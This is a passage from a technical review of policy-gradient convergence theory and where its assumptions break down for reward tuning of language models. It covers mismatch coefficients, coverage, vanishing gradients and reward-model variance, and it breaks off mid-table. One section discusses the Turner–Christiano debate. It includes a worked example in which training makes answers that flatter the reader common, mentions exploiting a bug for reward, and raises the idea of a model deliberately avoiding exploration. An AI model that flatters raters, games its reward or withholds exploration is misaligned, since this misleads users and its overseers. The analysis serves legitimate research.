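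The log barrier fixes this by adding $\frac{\lambda}{nk}\sum_{s,a}\log\pi(a\mid s)$ to the objective, a penalty that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. If the gradient of the penalised objective has length at most $\lambda/(2nk)$, then every action with a positive advantage has a probability of at least $1/(2k)$, so low probability cannot make its contribution to the gradient negligible. The gap is then at most $2\lambda D/(1-\gamma)$. This condition is demanding, since guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 in the example above requires $\lambda = 0.0005$ and a gradient no longer than $2.5\times10^{-8}$. The more common entropy bonus is a weaker safeguard because it stays bounded as probabilities approach zero.

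The natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each weight affects the policy's choices in the states it visits. In a softmax table, this cancels both the frequency of visits and the action's own probability. Each update then adds a multiple of the advantage to each weight:

$$\theta_{s,a}\leftarrow\theta_{s,a}+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A^\pi(s,a),$$

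where $\eta$ is the step size. A state that the policy visits once in a million runs gets the same correction as one that it visits every time.

The bound contains neither the number of states nor the mismatch coefficient because the proof tracks the KL divergence from the best policy to the current one, averaged over the states that the best policy visits. While the gap is large, the updates must either reduce this divergence or raise the value. If the initial policy is uniform, the divergence starts at no more than $\log k$ however many states there are, and the value is bounded. With step sizes that grow by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at each update, Xiao obtained a bound of $\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$, or about 530 updates in the example, although this version does depend on the mismatch. The natural gradient's benefit is also partly hypothetical, because the update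 needs accurate advantage estimates even in states that the policy almost never visits.

Many implementations of PPO, a popular policy gradient method, depart from the exact gradient by weighting all visited states equally, although the discounted objective gives later states less weight. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proved that tabular policies still converge to the optimal value under this biased update. For general policies, it showed only that the exact gradient becomes small at some points during training, within a bound that shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1. This particular bias disappears for text generation, where the objective has no discount.

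### Gradients that vanish far from the optimum

In the two-letter model, plain softmax training can stall far from the optimum even with exact gradients. Suppose the original policy is given separate weights for each letter in each state, and every run starts at the prompt. An initial b usually leads to a reward of 0, so the first updates make it rarer. But the policy can learn to follow it with another b only if it sometimes writes b first. With a step size of 1, the probability of an initial b falls to about $10^{-23}$, and b takes more than $10^{23}$ updates to become the more likely letter after an initial b. For nearly all of that time, the gradient is almost zero and the expected reward is about 0.5, half the maximum.

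If half the runs start with b already in the first position, the same method makes b the more likely letter in both positions within 500 updates. The natural gradient does this in 20 updates, even when every run starts at the prompt.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a similar result for a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward at the far end, a single starting state and a discount factor of $H/(H+1)$. Each state has four actions, and the policy gives the correct one a probability below 1/4. For long enough chains, the gradient and many of the higher derivatives then have norms of at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For $H = 1{,}000$, the first and second derivatives are below $10^{-119}$, yet the policy's value is at least 125 below the optimal value. The curvature would be too small to help methods that rely on it to escape flat regions.

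This is consistent with the gradient domination lemma, because the ratio of the best policy's visits to the current policy's grows at least in proportion to $4^H$. Methods that deliberately explore can solve the chain in polynomial time. The result does show that, without a condition on coverage, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small gap.

Good coverage is still not enough to make plain softmax training fast. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a process with at most three actions per state in which training runs start uniformly over all $n$ states, so the mismatch coefficient is at most $n$. The policy starts with uniform choices and receives exact gradients. Even so, for small step sizes $\eta$, reducing the average gap to 0.07 takes at least

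$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,n^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

The process is a chain of states. At each state, the best action yields more reward than the alternatives only after the policy has learned what to do at earlier states. Until then, training lowers the best action's probability, which shrinks its gradient and makes recovery slower. Li and colleagues show that the time to learn the right choice at one state grows at least as fast as the 1.5th power of the time needed two states earlier. Ignoring constant factors, if the first state takes 1,000 updates, every second state after it takes about 32,000, 5.6 million and then 13 billion.

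The gradient domination lemma applies to this process too, but it concerns derivatives with respect to probabilities. Derivatives with respect to softmax weights can be far smaller. A training run can therefore cover every state, have a near-zero gradient with respect to its weights, and still be far from optimal.

### Policies that do not fit in a table

When the policy class is restricted, correcting a choice at one state may force changes at others. Conservative policy iteration (Kakade and Langford, 2002) is an early method for this setting. In each round, a learning procedure produces a policy $\pi'$ that favours actions with high advantages in the states that the current policy $\pi$ visits. The updated policy follows $\pi'$ with a small probability $\alpha$ in each state, and $\pi$ otherwise.

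Whether to accept a proposal depends on its policy advantage:

$$\mathbb{A}_\pi(\pi')=\sum_s d_\mu^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

To first order, mixing in the proposal changes the objective by $\alpha\,\mathbb{A}_\pi(\pi')/(1-\gamma)$. The error in this estimate comes from the mixture visiting different states than $\pi$ does, and it shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^2$. So if the policy advantage is positive, a small enough $\alpha$ guarantees an improvement, but switching to $\pi'$ completely may not improve the objective.

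The method stops when it cannot find a proposal whose policy advantage exceeds a threshold. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) shows that this takes at most $72\gamma V_{\max}^2/\tau^2$ rounds for a threshold $\tau$ and values of size at most $V_{\max}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, values up to 10 and a threshold of 0.1, the bound is 648,000 rounds.

If no policy at all has a policy advantage above $\varepsilon$ at stopping, the gap is at most $D\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The mismatch coefficient $D$ matters here as it does for tabular policies. For example, when every run starts at the prompt, the two-letter policy that always writes *a* passes this test with $\varepsilon = 0$. Langford's annotated list *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis* accordingly describes the 2002 result as requiring an oracle for the optimal state distribution.

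The method has seen little practical use. Every round adds another policy to the mixture, so the stored policy keeps growing. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version that uses function approximation, such as a neural network, keeps the guarantee of improvement at each step.

A similar guarantee holds for any algorithm that reaches a local optimum in a suitable sense. Scherrer and Geist (2013), in *Policy Search*, consider convex classes, which contain every mixture of their members. They call a policy an $\varepsilon$-local optimum if mixing in a small amount of any other policy in the class raises the training objective at a rate of at most $\varepsilon$. For such a policy,

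$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\mathcal{E}}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon\right).$$

The term $\mathcal{E}$, called the greedy complexity of the class, measures how much one-step improvement the restriction can rule out. For each policy in the class, the shortfall is the best possible one-step improvement minus the best one available within the class, both averaged over the states that the policy visits. $\mathcal{E}$ is the largest such shortfall. It is zero for a full table, so every exact local optimum there is global when the starting states used in training cover all states.

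The same bound holds with any other policy in place of the best one. If training runs start from the states that a known good policy visits, a local optimum is nearly as good as that policy, up to the error the restriction introduces.

The policies that a neural network can represent generally do not form a convex class. Averaging the weights of two networks usually gives different probabilities from averaging their outputs, and there may be no weights that produce the averaged outputs. A local optimum in the weights therefore may not satisfy Scherrer and Geist's definition.

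### Closure under policy improvement

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* replaces convexity with the condition that the policy class is closed under policy improvement. This means that for every policy $\pi$ in the class, the class also contains a policy that chooses the best action at every state if $\pi$ chooses all later actions. A round of policy iteration that starts inside the class can therefore end inside it.

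The theorem also assumes that training starts cover the states that the best policy visits, and that the one-step improvement problem has no suboptimal stationary points. Then every stationary point of the full objective is globally optimal. The full objective has the same gradient as the one-step problem, in which the visited states and the later choices stay fixed. A policy at a stationary point is therefore the best in its class for the one-step problem. By closure, no policy outside the class does better at that problem either. So no action has a positive advantage in the states that the policy visits, and by coverage the same is true in the states that the best policy visits.

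Closure is a stronger condition than requiring the class to contain an optimal policy, but a weaker one than requiring it to contain every policy. For example, the paper shows that the class of linear policies is closed in a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, even though it doesn't contain every policy.

A process with two states, left and right, shows the difference. Each period, the policy chooses the next state. Staying left costs 1, staying right costs nothing, and moving in either direction costs 2. The policy class has one parameter $\theta$, the probability of choosing right in either state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in each state, $\theta=1$ is optimal and costs 1 on average, while $\theta=0$ costs 10.5. Yet raising $\theta$ slightly from 0 increases the cost, because the policy usually follows an occasional move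 right with a move back, and each move costs 2. Gradient descent from any $\theta$ below about 0.32 ends at 0.

When $\theta$ is 0, the best one-step change is to stay put in both states. This requires choosing left in one state and right in the other, which the policy class cannot do. Poor coverage does not cause the failure, because half the runs start on the right.

One exception is a process with a fixed number of steps in which each step has its own parameters. The policy class then need only contain a policy that is optimal from every state, provided that training covers all the states that policies in the class can reach and that the problem of choosing each step's action, with optimal actions afterwards, has no suboptimal stationary points. The parameters for the last step can converge first, and the earlier ones can then adjust to them. A language model uses the same weights for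 every token, so it does not have this structure.

### Stationary points without closure

When closure fails, a stationary point of an unconstrained set of weights satisfies only

$$\sum_s d_\mu^\pi(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a)=0.$$

This means that the gains and losses from any small change in the weights cancel to first order, on average over the visited states. Individual advantages can still be large. In the two-letter network with a single weight, the gradient is zero at $p = 8/11$. At that point, the policy starts with b 27 percent of the time, and writing another b next has an advantage of 0.73. Changing the weight to make this second b more likely would also make b more likely in places where it does harm.

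Suppose the policy class is almost closed, meaning that the best one-step improvement inside the class is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best unrestricted one, averaged over visited states. Suppose also that the one-step problem has no bad stationary points. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* shows that the total discounted cost of a stationary policy then exceeds the optimum by at most $D\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

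*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives a similar bound for a variant of the natural gradient with log-linear policies, which apply a softmax to a weighted sum of features. After enough updates and samples, the remaining gap to any comparison policy is at most $\sqrt{4k\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}/(1-\gamma)$, where $k$ is the number of actions and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the mean squared error with which the features predict action values in the states that the comparison policy visits. With 10 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.0001, the bound is 0.63.

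Under these bounds, a small average shortfall can still allow a large gap. In the two-state process at $\theta = 0$, the policy could save 1.1 by staying in the right state once, but it spends only 5 percent of its discounted time there, so the average shortfall is 0.055. With a mismatch coefficient of 1.9, the same calculation bounds the gap by 10.45, and the true gap is 9.5.

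## Which of these assumptions fail for language models?

A language model has finitely many states when its answers have a maximum length, so the Bellman equation, policy iteration and the performance difference lemma hold exactly as stated. The difficulty is doing what the theorems require, such as visiting every state, storing a separate entry for each, or starting training runs from the states that a better policy would reach.

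### Counting the states

Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a prompt has $128{,}256^{1000}$, or about $10^{5108}$, possible answers of 1,000 tokens. One round of policy iteration would have to evaluate all of them. A billion computers, each scoring a billion answers per second since the Big Bang, would have scored about $10^{35}$.

The way these states connect also limits how much a table can reuse what it learns. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes the process as deterministic, known and tree-structured, because a policy can only append tokens. Every text therefore has exactly one history, and no state can recur within an answer. A robot on a grid can reach the same square by many routes and reuse what it learned there, but two answers that differ in their first token never share a state again, even if all their later words are the same. A table would treat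 "The capital is Paris" and "Its capital is Paris" as unrelated from the first word on.

The policy also cannot remove a bad token unless it has a way to delete text. It can write that the last sentence was wrong, but this only extends the same sequence.

### The mismatch for a single best answer

Gradient domination needs training to cover only the states that the best policy visits, but the mismatch coefficient can still be enormous.

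Suppose a prompt has one best answer, 100 tokens long, and the current policy gives its tokens probabilities with a geometric mean of 0.5. The policy then generates the whole answer with probability $0.5^{100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. The best policy generates it every time, so it reaches the end of the answer about $10^{30}$ times as often. Using the gradient to certify a gap of at most 0.5 would therefore require $G(\pi)$ to be below about $5\times10^{-31}$.

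The ratio depends heavily on how confident the policy already is:

| Average token probability | Ratio for 100 tokens | Ratio for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10^{30}$ | $10^{301}$ |
| 0.9 | 38,000 | $6\times10^{45}$ |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 23,000 |

A single best answer is the worst case, but on a maths problem an automatic checker may give a score of 1 to every text that ends with the right number. We can then compare the current policy with a version of itself restricted to its successful answers. This version always scores 1, and it visits no state more than $1/P$ times as often as the current policy, where $P$ is the current policy's chance of success. If the current policy solves the problem on one attempt in ten, the restricted version visits each state at most 10 times as often, however long the answers are.

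A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. But the performance difference lemma holds for any comparison policy, so we can use the policy restricted to answers that score within 0.1 of the maximum and add 0.1 to the resulting bound. The ratio is then one over the probability of such an answer. We can't estimate that probability without knowing the maximum.

### Coverage in place of state counts

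Several recent theorems replace the number of states with a measure of this kind. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define the response coverage of a policy as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of best answers to prompt $x$. This is the average number of samples it takes to get a best answer, so smaller is better. It directly controls best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance of missing every best answer is at most $\mathcal{C}_\pi/N$, so with $\mathcal{C}_\pi=10$, 200 samples keep it below 5 percent.

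Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case where gradient training does worse from the same starting point. There is one prompt, each whole answer is a single action with its own softmax weight, the gradients are exact, and the reference policy has a response coverage of at most 6. REINFORCE raises the expected reward at every update, but the probability of the best answer first falls to an exponentially small value. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ then takes a number of updates that grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This example involves only one decision, whereas the slow chain that Li and colleagues built needed many dependent decisions.

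A KL penalty toward the reference policy doesn't prevent the collapse. To allow a gap as small as $\varepsilon$, the penalty has to be so weak that it pulls the policy back only after the best answer has become extremely rare. What does help is a strong penalty with a reference policy that developers periodically reset to the latest policy. If training solved each stage exactly, the gap after $t$ resets would be at most

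$$\frac{\beta\log\mathcal{C}_{\text{ref}}}{t},$$

where $\mathcal{C}_{\text{ref}}$ is the response coverage of the original reference policy. With $\beta=1$, a gap of 0.05 takes at most 47 resets if $\mathcal{C}_{\text{ref}}$ is 10, and still only about 1,400 if it is $10^{30}$.

The logarithm disappears when training has to use samples. For a simplified PPO with resets, the proven bounds on the number of updates and the number of samples are both proportional to $\mathcal{C}_{\text{ref}}/\varepsilon^3$. This result also assumes that the policy is a softmax over fixed features and that the reward is linear in the same features.

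Any method that can only sample from the model faces a similar limit. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider the regularised objective and prove that the number of samples an algorithm must draw is, in the worst case, at least on the order of

$$\min\big\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\}.$$

Here $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the best regularised policy and under the reference policy, and scores lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The exponential appears because the best regularised policy cannot raise the probability of any answer by more than that factor. For scores up to 1, the factor is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and $10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.01$. Foster and colleagues also describe methods that explore actively and need scores for far fewer answers, even when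 coverage is poor. So when coverage is poor, finding a good policy takes a lot of computation even if it needs few scores.

With a KL penalty, a small gap also guarantees some coverage. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds the average probability ratio between the best regularised policy and the current one by 1 plus a multiple of the gap. But the multiple is so large that, for scores between 0 and 1, $\beta=0.1$ and a gap of 0.01, the bound is about 50 million. Without the penalty, there is no such bound. For example, if two answers score 1 and 0.99, a policy that always writes the second has a gap of only 0.01 but never writes the first.

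Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, show what happens on prompts where the initial model has almost no chance of success. Their model also has fixed features, and each prompt has one correct answer whose every token some weight vector favours over the alternatives by a margin of at least $m$. If the initial model writes the correct answer with probability $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient can raise this to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

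$$\frac{1/\alpha+1/\varepsilon}{m^2}$$

scored answers, ignoring logarithms. With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$ and $m=0.1$, that is 20,000. With $\alpha=10^{-30}$ it is $10^{32}$.

A reward that checks the answer after every token avoids this explosion. The number of checks then grows in proportion to the answer's length and, at worst, also to the vocabulary size. For a 100-token answer and Llama 3's vocabulary, the product of the two is about 13 million. In an experiment by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, accuracy on prompts that the initial model almost never answered correctly stayed near zero when only the final answer earned a reward, but improved with token-by-token checks.

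*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines another measure, the coverage profile, which a few rare answers can't dominate. It is the probability that a good policy writes an answer at least $N$ times as likely under that policy as under the model. Suppose the ratio of these two likelihoods is below 100 for 97 percent of the good policy's answers and $10^{30}$ for the rest. If rewards are 0 or 1, best-of-N sampling with around 100 samples loses only about 3 percentage points, up to a constant factor, even though the largest ratio suggests that the task is hopeless.

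Coverage still depends on what we compare the model with. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning (2025)* uses coverability, the smallest mismatch that a single sampling distribution can achieve against every policy in a class. If the class contains all policies, the distribution has to include every answer, and the mismatch is again $10^{5108}$.

These theorems explain when tuning can succeed, but they don't provide a certificate. Chen and colleagues point out that the coverage profile can't be estimated in general, because it depends on the probabilities of an unknown distribution. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the maximum score is known, which already limits the gap to 1 minus the success rate.

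### Shared weights and sampled scores

No computer can store a table with $10^{5108}$ rows, so a language model uses the same weights in every state. Sharing weights makes training possible, because an update on one answer also changes the policy in states that no run has visited. But it also means that correcting one choice can make others worse.

The network can represent almost none of the possible policies. Ten billion weights of 16 bits each have about $10^{48{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, while the number of deterministic policies for 1,000-token answers is a power of ten whose exponent has more than 5,000 digits. Closure under policy improvement requires the network to represent only particular policies, but training gives no reason to assume that it can.

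The theorems also assume exact values, but developers have only the scores of sampled answers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues note that with right-or-wrong rewards, the REINFORCE estimate of the gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct answer.

### When the model acts as an agent

A language model that runs programs, searches the web or talks with a user does not control everything that enters its text. A program's output may depend on files the model has not read, and a user's reply may depend on intentions the user has not stated. Theorists call this process partially observable because the policy receives observations, not the full state.

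*Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments* (Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar, 2018) cites earlier work showing that methods designed for fully visible states can produce arbitrarily bad policies when part of the state is hidden. The usual remedy is to treat the whole history as the state, as an agent does when it conditions on its full transcript. The finite theorems then apply to transcripts, with values that average over whatever remains hidden. But finding the best policy with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve the problem in general.

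Long tasks create a further problem when the transcript outgrows the model's context window and the software drops or summarises the older parts. Suppose an agent has to send one email and then finish, but its summary doesn't record whether it has sent the email. It sees the same text before both decisions. If it sends with probability $p$ each time and otherwise finishes, it succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25, whereas an agent that remembered whether it had sent the email would always succeed.

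Two parts of the finite theory fail in this example. The best forgetful policy flips a coin, whereas a fully visible process always has a deterministic optimal policy. The one-token test also indicates an improvement that the agent cannot make. Sending for certain at the first decision only would double the chance of success, but the agent cannot tell which decision is first.

Testing an agent is also harder in practice, because the tester would have to restore the files, websites and people the agent was dealing with to their earlier state before each continuation used to estimate an advantage.

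### Answers of unlimited length

The theorems can fail without a limit on length. *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (Ross, 1972) gives two examples that carry over easily to text.

Suppose finishing an answer carries a penalty of 1 and writing another token carries none. A policy that always stops at once gets a total penalty of 1. Writing any finite number of extra tokens before stopping gives the same total, so this policy passes the one-token test at every state. But it isn't optimal, because a policy that never stops gets a total penalty of 0.

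The performance difference lemma shows where the proof fails. Over the first $n$ tokens, the advantages and any rewards determine the change in value from the prompt to the current text. When an answer ends, the value of the text is its actual score. In an endless text, the value stays at −1, the penalty for stopping under the old policy, which the rival never incurs because it never stops.

Suppose instead that stopping after $n$ tokens gives a reward of $1-1/n$. Stopping one token later always gives slightly more, so no optimal policy exists. The value $V^*$ is now an upper limit that no policy reaches, and it equals 1 in every state. Continuing is the only choice that preserves this value, but a policy that always continues never finishes and gets zero reward. If policy iteration starts from the policy that stops in every state, it switches to this policy in its first round, which reduces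 all the values to zero.

The lack of an optimal policy is not very serious, because a policy that stops after 1,000 tokens comes within 0.001 of the limit. Methods that choose each token by its $V^*$ are more dangerous.

These examples mark the limits of two classical theorems, which Ross proves in a simple form:

| | Rewards never negative | Costs never negative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Blackwell (1967), *Positive dynamic programming* | Strauch (1966), *Negative dynamic programming* |
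| What is guaranteed | A policy is optimal exactly when its own values satisfy the Bellman equation | Choosing the best action according to $V^*$ gives an optimal policy |
| What can fail | Building a policy from $V^*$, as with the payoff $1-1/n$ | Verifying a policy from its own values, as with the cost of stopping |

Blackwell's result holds because a policy that satisfies the equation does at least as well as following any other policy for $n$ steps and then switching back. If no rewards are negative, the total reward after switching back is at least zero, so the original policy does at least as well as the other policy does in its first $n$ steps, for every $n$. In the stopping example, the total reward after switching back is −1, so the argument fails.

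Bradley–Terry scores fit neither case neatly, because their zero point is arbitrary. A text that never ends has no score, so its rank depends on that zero point. If an endless text counts as 0 and all finished texts score between −5 and −1, never finishing is the best policy, but adding 10 to every finished text's score makes it the worst.

Theorists often exclude endless texts by assumption. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation (2026)*, for example, assumes that generation ends with probability one under every policy it considers. This assumption fixes the stopping example, because every remaining policy has cost 1, but the example with payoff $1-1/n$ still has no best policy. Ross shows that when costs are never negative, verification works if a single bound on the number of steps holds for every policy. A length limit provides such a bound and also guarantees that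 an optimal policy exists.

With a token limit, the result depends on how developers score answers that reach it. If a cut-off answer also gets a penalty of 1, stopping at once is optimal. If it gets no penalty, the policy that always stops fails the one-token test, but only at a state one token before the limit, which it never visits. Policy iteration then needs as many rounds as there are tokens in the limit to correct the choice at the prompt.

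A discount also repairs the theorem, and the failure then shows up immediately. At $\gamma=0.999$, waiting one token reduces the cost of stopping from 1 to 0.999, an advantage of 0.001. Ju and Lan's upper bound multiplies this advantage by 1,000, which gives exactly the true gap of 1. But a discount can change which policy is best. With the payoff $1-1/n$, the same discount makes it optimal to stop after 32 tokens, where the undiscounted payoff is 0.969, even though every longer answer has a higher one.

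### Does incomplete exploration make the theorems irrelevant?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that convergence theorems do not apply to realistic agents, even loosely. His example is an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration would pass the drug's high value back from state to state until the agent's policy was to go and get it. People can avoid this because their learning doesn't force them to try the drug. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

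Turner uses this to argue more broadly that policy gradient methods such as PPO strengthen whatever computations led to reward. A robot rewarded for putting away trash may therefore learn to care about trash and not about reward. He also argues that selecting for high reward equally selects for anything that reliably accompanies it.

Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent still favours policies that get more reward. A policy that understands the world and picks actions because it expects them to earn reward will tend to outscore one that only tries to complete the task, so he expects training to select it over time. He doesn't think incomplete exploration changes this unless the reward matches task completion perfectly in practice, because otherwise ordinary training already includes cases where reward and task completion differ. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of human feedback,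 where a model can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will reward.

Turner is right that no realistic training run meets the conditions of the tabular theorems. For a chatbot, this is because there are too many possible texts to try, not because trying them is dangerous, since a terrible answer in training just gets a low score. Danger matters more for agents that act outside a sandbox. But "not even in spirit" goes too far, because the coverage theorems guarantee near-optimal policies without visiting most states, if the initial model already gives good answers often enough. *On-Line Policy Iteration for Infinite Horizon Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2021) also proves that an algorithm that improves the policy only at the states it encounters converges in finitely many stages to a type of locally optimal policy.

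Christiano's argument depends on how often the better behaviour occurs. In a softmax over whole answers, the gradient for an answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. If 5 percent of sampled answers flatter the reader and flattery adds 0.2 to the score, the combined gradient on those answers is about 0.01, and training will soon make flattery common. An answer that exploits a bug for 1,000 points but has a probability of $10^{-30}$ has a gradient of only $10^{-27}$, and no training run will sample it.

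Selection can even make the best answer rarer. In the example by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, this happens although every update increases the expected reward and the initial policy produced the best answer at least one time in six. So Christiano's reply is convincing for small, frequent differences between reward and task completion, such as those Finnveden describes, but much weaker for strategies that are rewarded only after a long sequence of unlikely tokens. Turner also raises the possibility that a model deliberately avoids exploring some behaviour, which would further weaken selection for that behaviour.

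## Can a small gradient show that a language model is locally optimal?

A small gradient cannot rule out much better answers elsewhere, because answers the model rarely gives add almost nothing to the gradient. It might still support the weaker claim that no small change to the weights would help. Unless some weight is at a limit, the gradient is zero at every local optimum in the weights, so a gradient that clearly differs from zero shows that the model is not locally optimal. Using a small gradient to show that a model is locally optimal is much harder, because the gradient can be tiny far from any local optimum, the gradient of a real language model is difficult to measure, and even a gradient of exactly zero does not establish that the model is at a maximum.

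### The gradient of the two-letter model

For the original two-letter policy, stored as a softmax table, the product of visit frequency, letter probability and advantage gives these derivatives:

| Text so far | Derivative for a | Derivative for b |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | +0.0048 | −0.0048 |
| a | +0.0010 | −0.0010 |
| b | −0.0001 | +0.0001 |

The norm (length) of this gradient is 0.007, while the optimality gap is 0.506. The gradient at the first letter points away from the best answer, bb. Only the last row points toward bb, and its entries are about fifty times smaller than those in the first row.

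A small gradient in a tabular softmax policy indicates a flat region, not a nearby local optimum. The policy has no suboptimal stationary points, and it approaches its optimum only as its weights go to infinity.

A gradient length of 0.007 also has no meaning on its own. If the network stored each weight at a tenth of its size and multiplied it by ten before the softmax, the policy would be the same but the gradient would be ten times as long. A threshold for "small enough" therefore depends on how the network is built. The gradient domination lemma uses the gradient to bound the gap to the optimum, but it applies only to tabular policies, and the bound includes a mismatch ratio, which is 100 here.

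### When all the likely answers score alike

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a prompt's gradient must be small whenever the policy's answers to it have similar scores. With rewards between −1 and 1 and answers of $L$ tokens,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V^\pi(x)\| \;\le\; 6L\kappa\;\mathrm{SD}_x^{2/3}.$$

Here $\mathrm{SD}_x$ is the standard deviation of the rewards of answers sampled for prompt $x$, and $\kappa$ is the most that a unit change in the weights can change the network's pre-softmax outputs, to first order. If $\mathrm{SD}_x$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100.

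The gradient is an average over sampled answers. Each answer contributes its score minus the mean score, multiplied by the direction in weight space that makes that answer more likely. If every likely answer scores about the same as the mean, every term is close to zero, so the gradient is small. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to this average gives the bound $\kappa\sqrt{L}\,\mathrm{SD}_x$, which is tighter than the theorem's. In the two-letter model, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.051 and $\kappa$ is 1, so the theorem bounds the gradient by 1.64 and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument bounds it by 0.072.

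Neither bound includes the expected reward. The gradient is small both for a policy that always gives excellent answers and for one that always gives equally poor answers.

However, the gradient can be small even when the spread of rewards isn't. The network with a single shared weight has a gradient of zero at $p = 8/11$, where the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a REINFORCE update is at least proportional to the variance of the rewards. But its constants depend on the model, and the shared-weight network shows that no positive constant works for every model.

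### How this slowed early reward tuning

In their 2023 experiments, Razin and colleagues used PPO to tune two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on the seven datasets of GRUE, a benchmark of text generation tasks. They estimated the mean and spread of each prompt's rewards from ten answers. In three of the datasets (NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen), many prompts had a low mean reward and almost no spread. On such prompts, the pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all its answers were equally bad.

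Reward tuning changed scores less on prompts whose rewards initially had a small spread. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the size of the change in its mean reward was 0.48, compared with 0.05 for supervised tuning on example answers.

Poor exploration could also explain this pattern, because the sampled answers may have missed the good ones. To rule that out, Razin and colleagues ran controlled experiments on classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute gradients exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded one label with 1 and the rest with −1. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among those the model had learned to give. Reward tuning failed to learn these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised tuning learned them quickly. For a simplified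 linear model, they proved that reward tuning takes time at least proportional to $1/\mathrm{SD}^2$, while supervised tuning takes time at most proportional to $\ln(1/\mathrm{SD})$. Ignoring constants, a reward standard deviation of 0.01 makes these bounds 10,000 and about 5.

Higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus all failed to help. Supervised tuning before the reward tuning raised the final training reward on NarrativeQA from 0.10 to 0.54. Supervised tuning with 1 percent of the example answers and 40 percent of the usual steps still let reward tuning reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after a full supervised phase. Since the standard recipe starts with supervised tuning, today's models rarely begin reward tuning with answers that all miss the task. But the spread of rewards also depends on the reward model.

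### Accurate reward models with flat objectives

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. The gradient depends on how much the scores differ, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Suppose we change the scores of ab and ba from 0.4 and 0 to 0.499 and 0.498. The ranking of the four answers is unchanged, bb still scores 1, and the optimality gap is still 0.5. But the gradient's norm falls from 0.007 to 0.00008. The gradient now points toward bb at both letters, because starting with b no longer risks a much lower score. Someone who looked only at the norm would conclude that the policy was far closer to an optimum than before.

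*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this from a single gradient to the course of training. It proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the −1/3 power of the variance of the initial policy's rewards. A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises this minimum tenfold. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective also shrink with the variance, which prevents the gradient from starting small and then growing quickly.

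To test the theory, the team tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and UltraFeedback's answers. They also made one that ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did but gave scores closer together. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured the following for the initial policy:

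| Reward model | Variance of rewards | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
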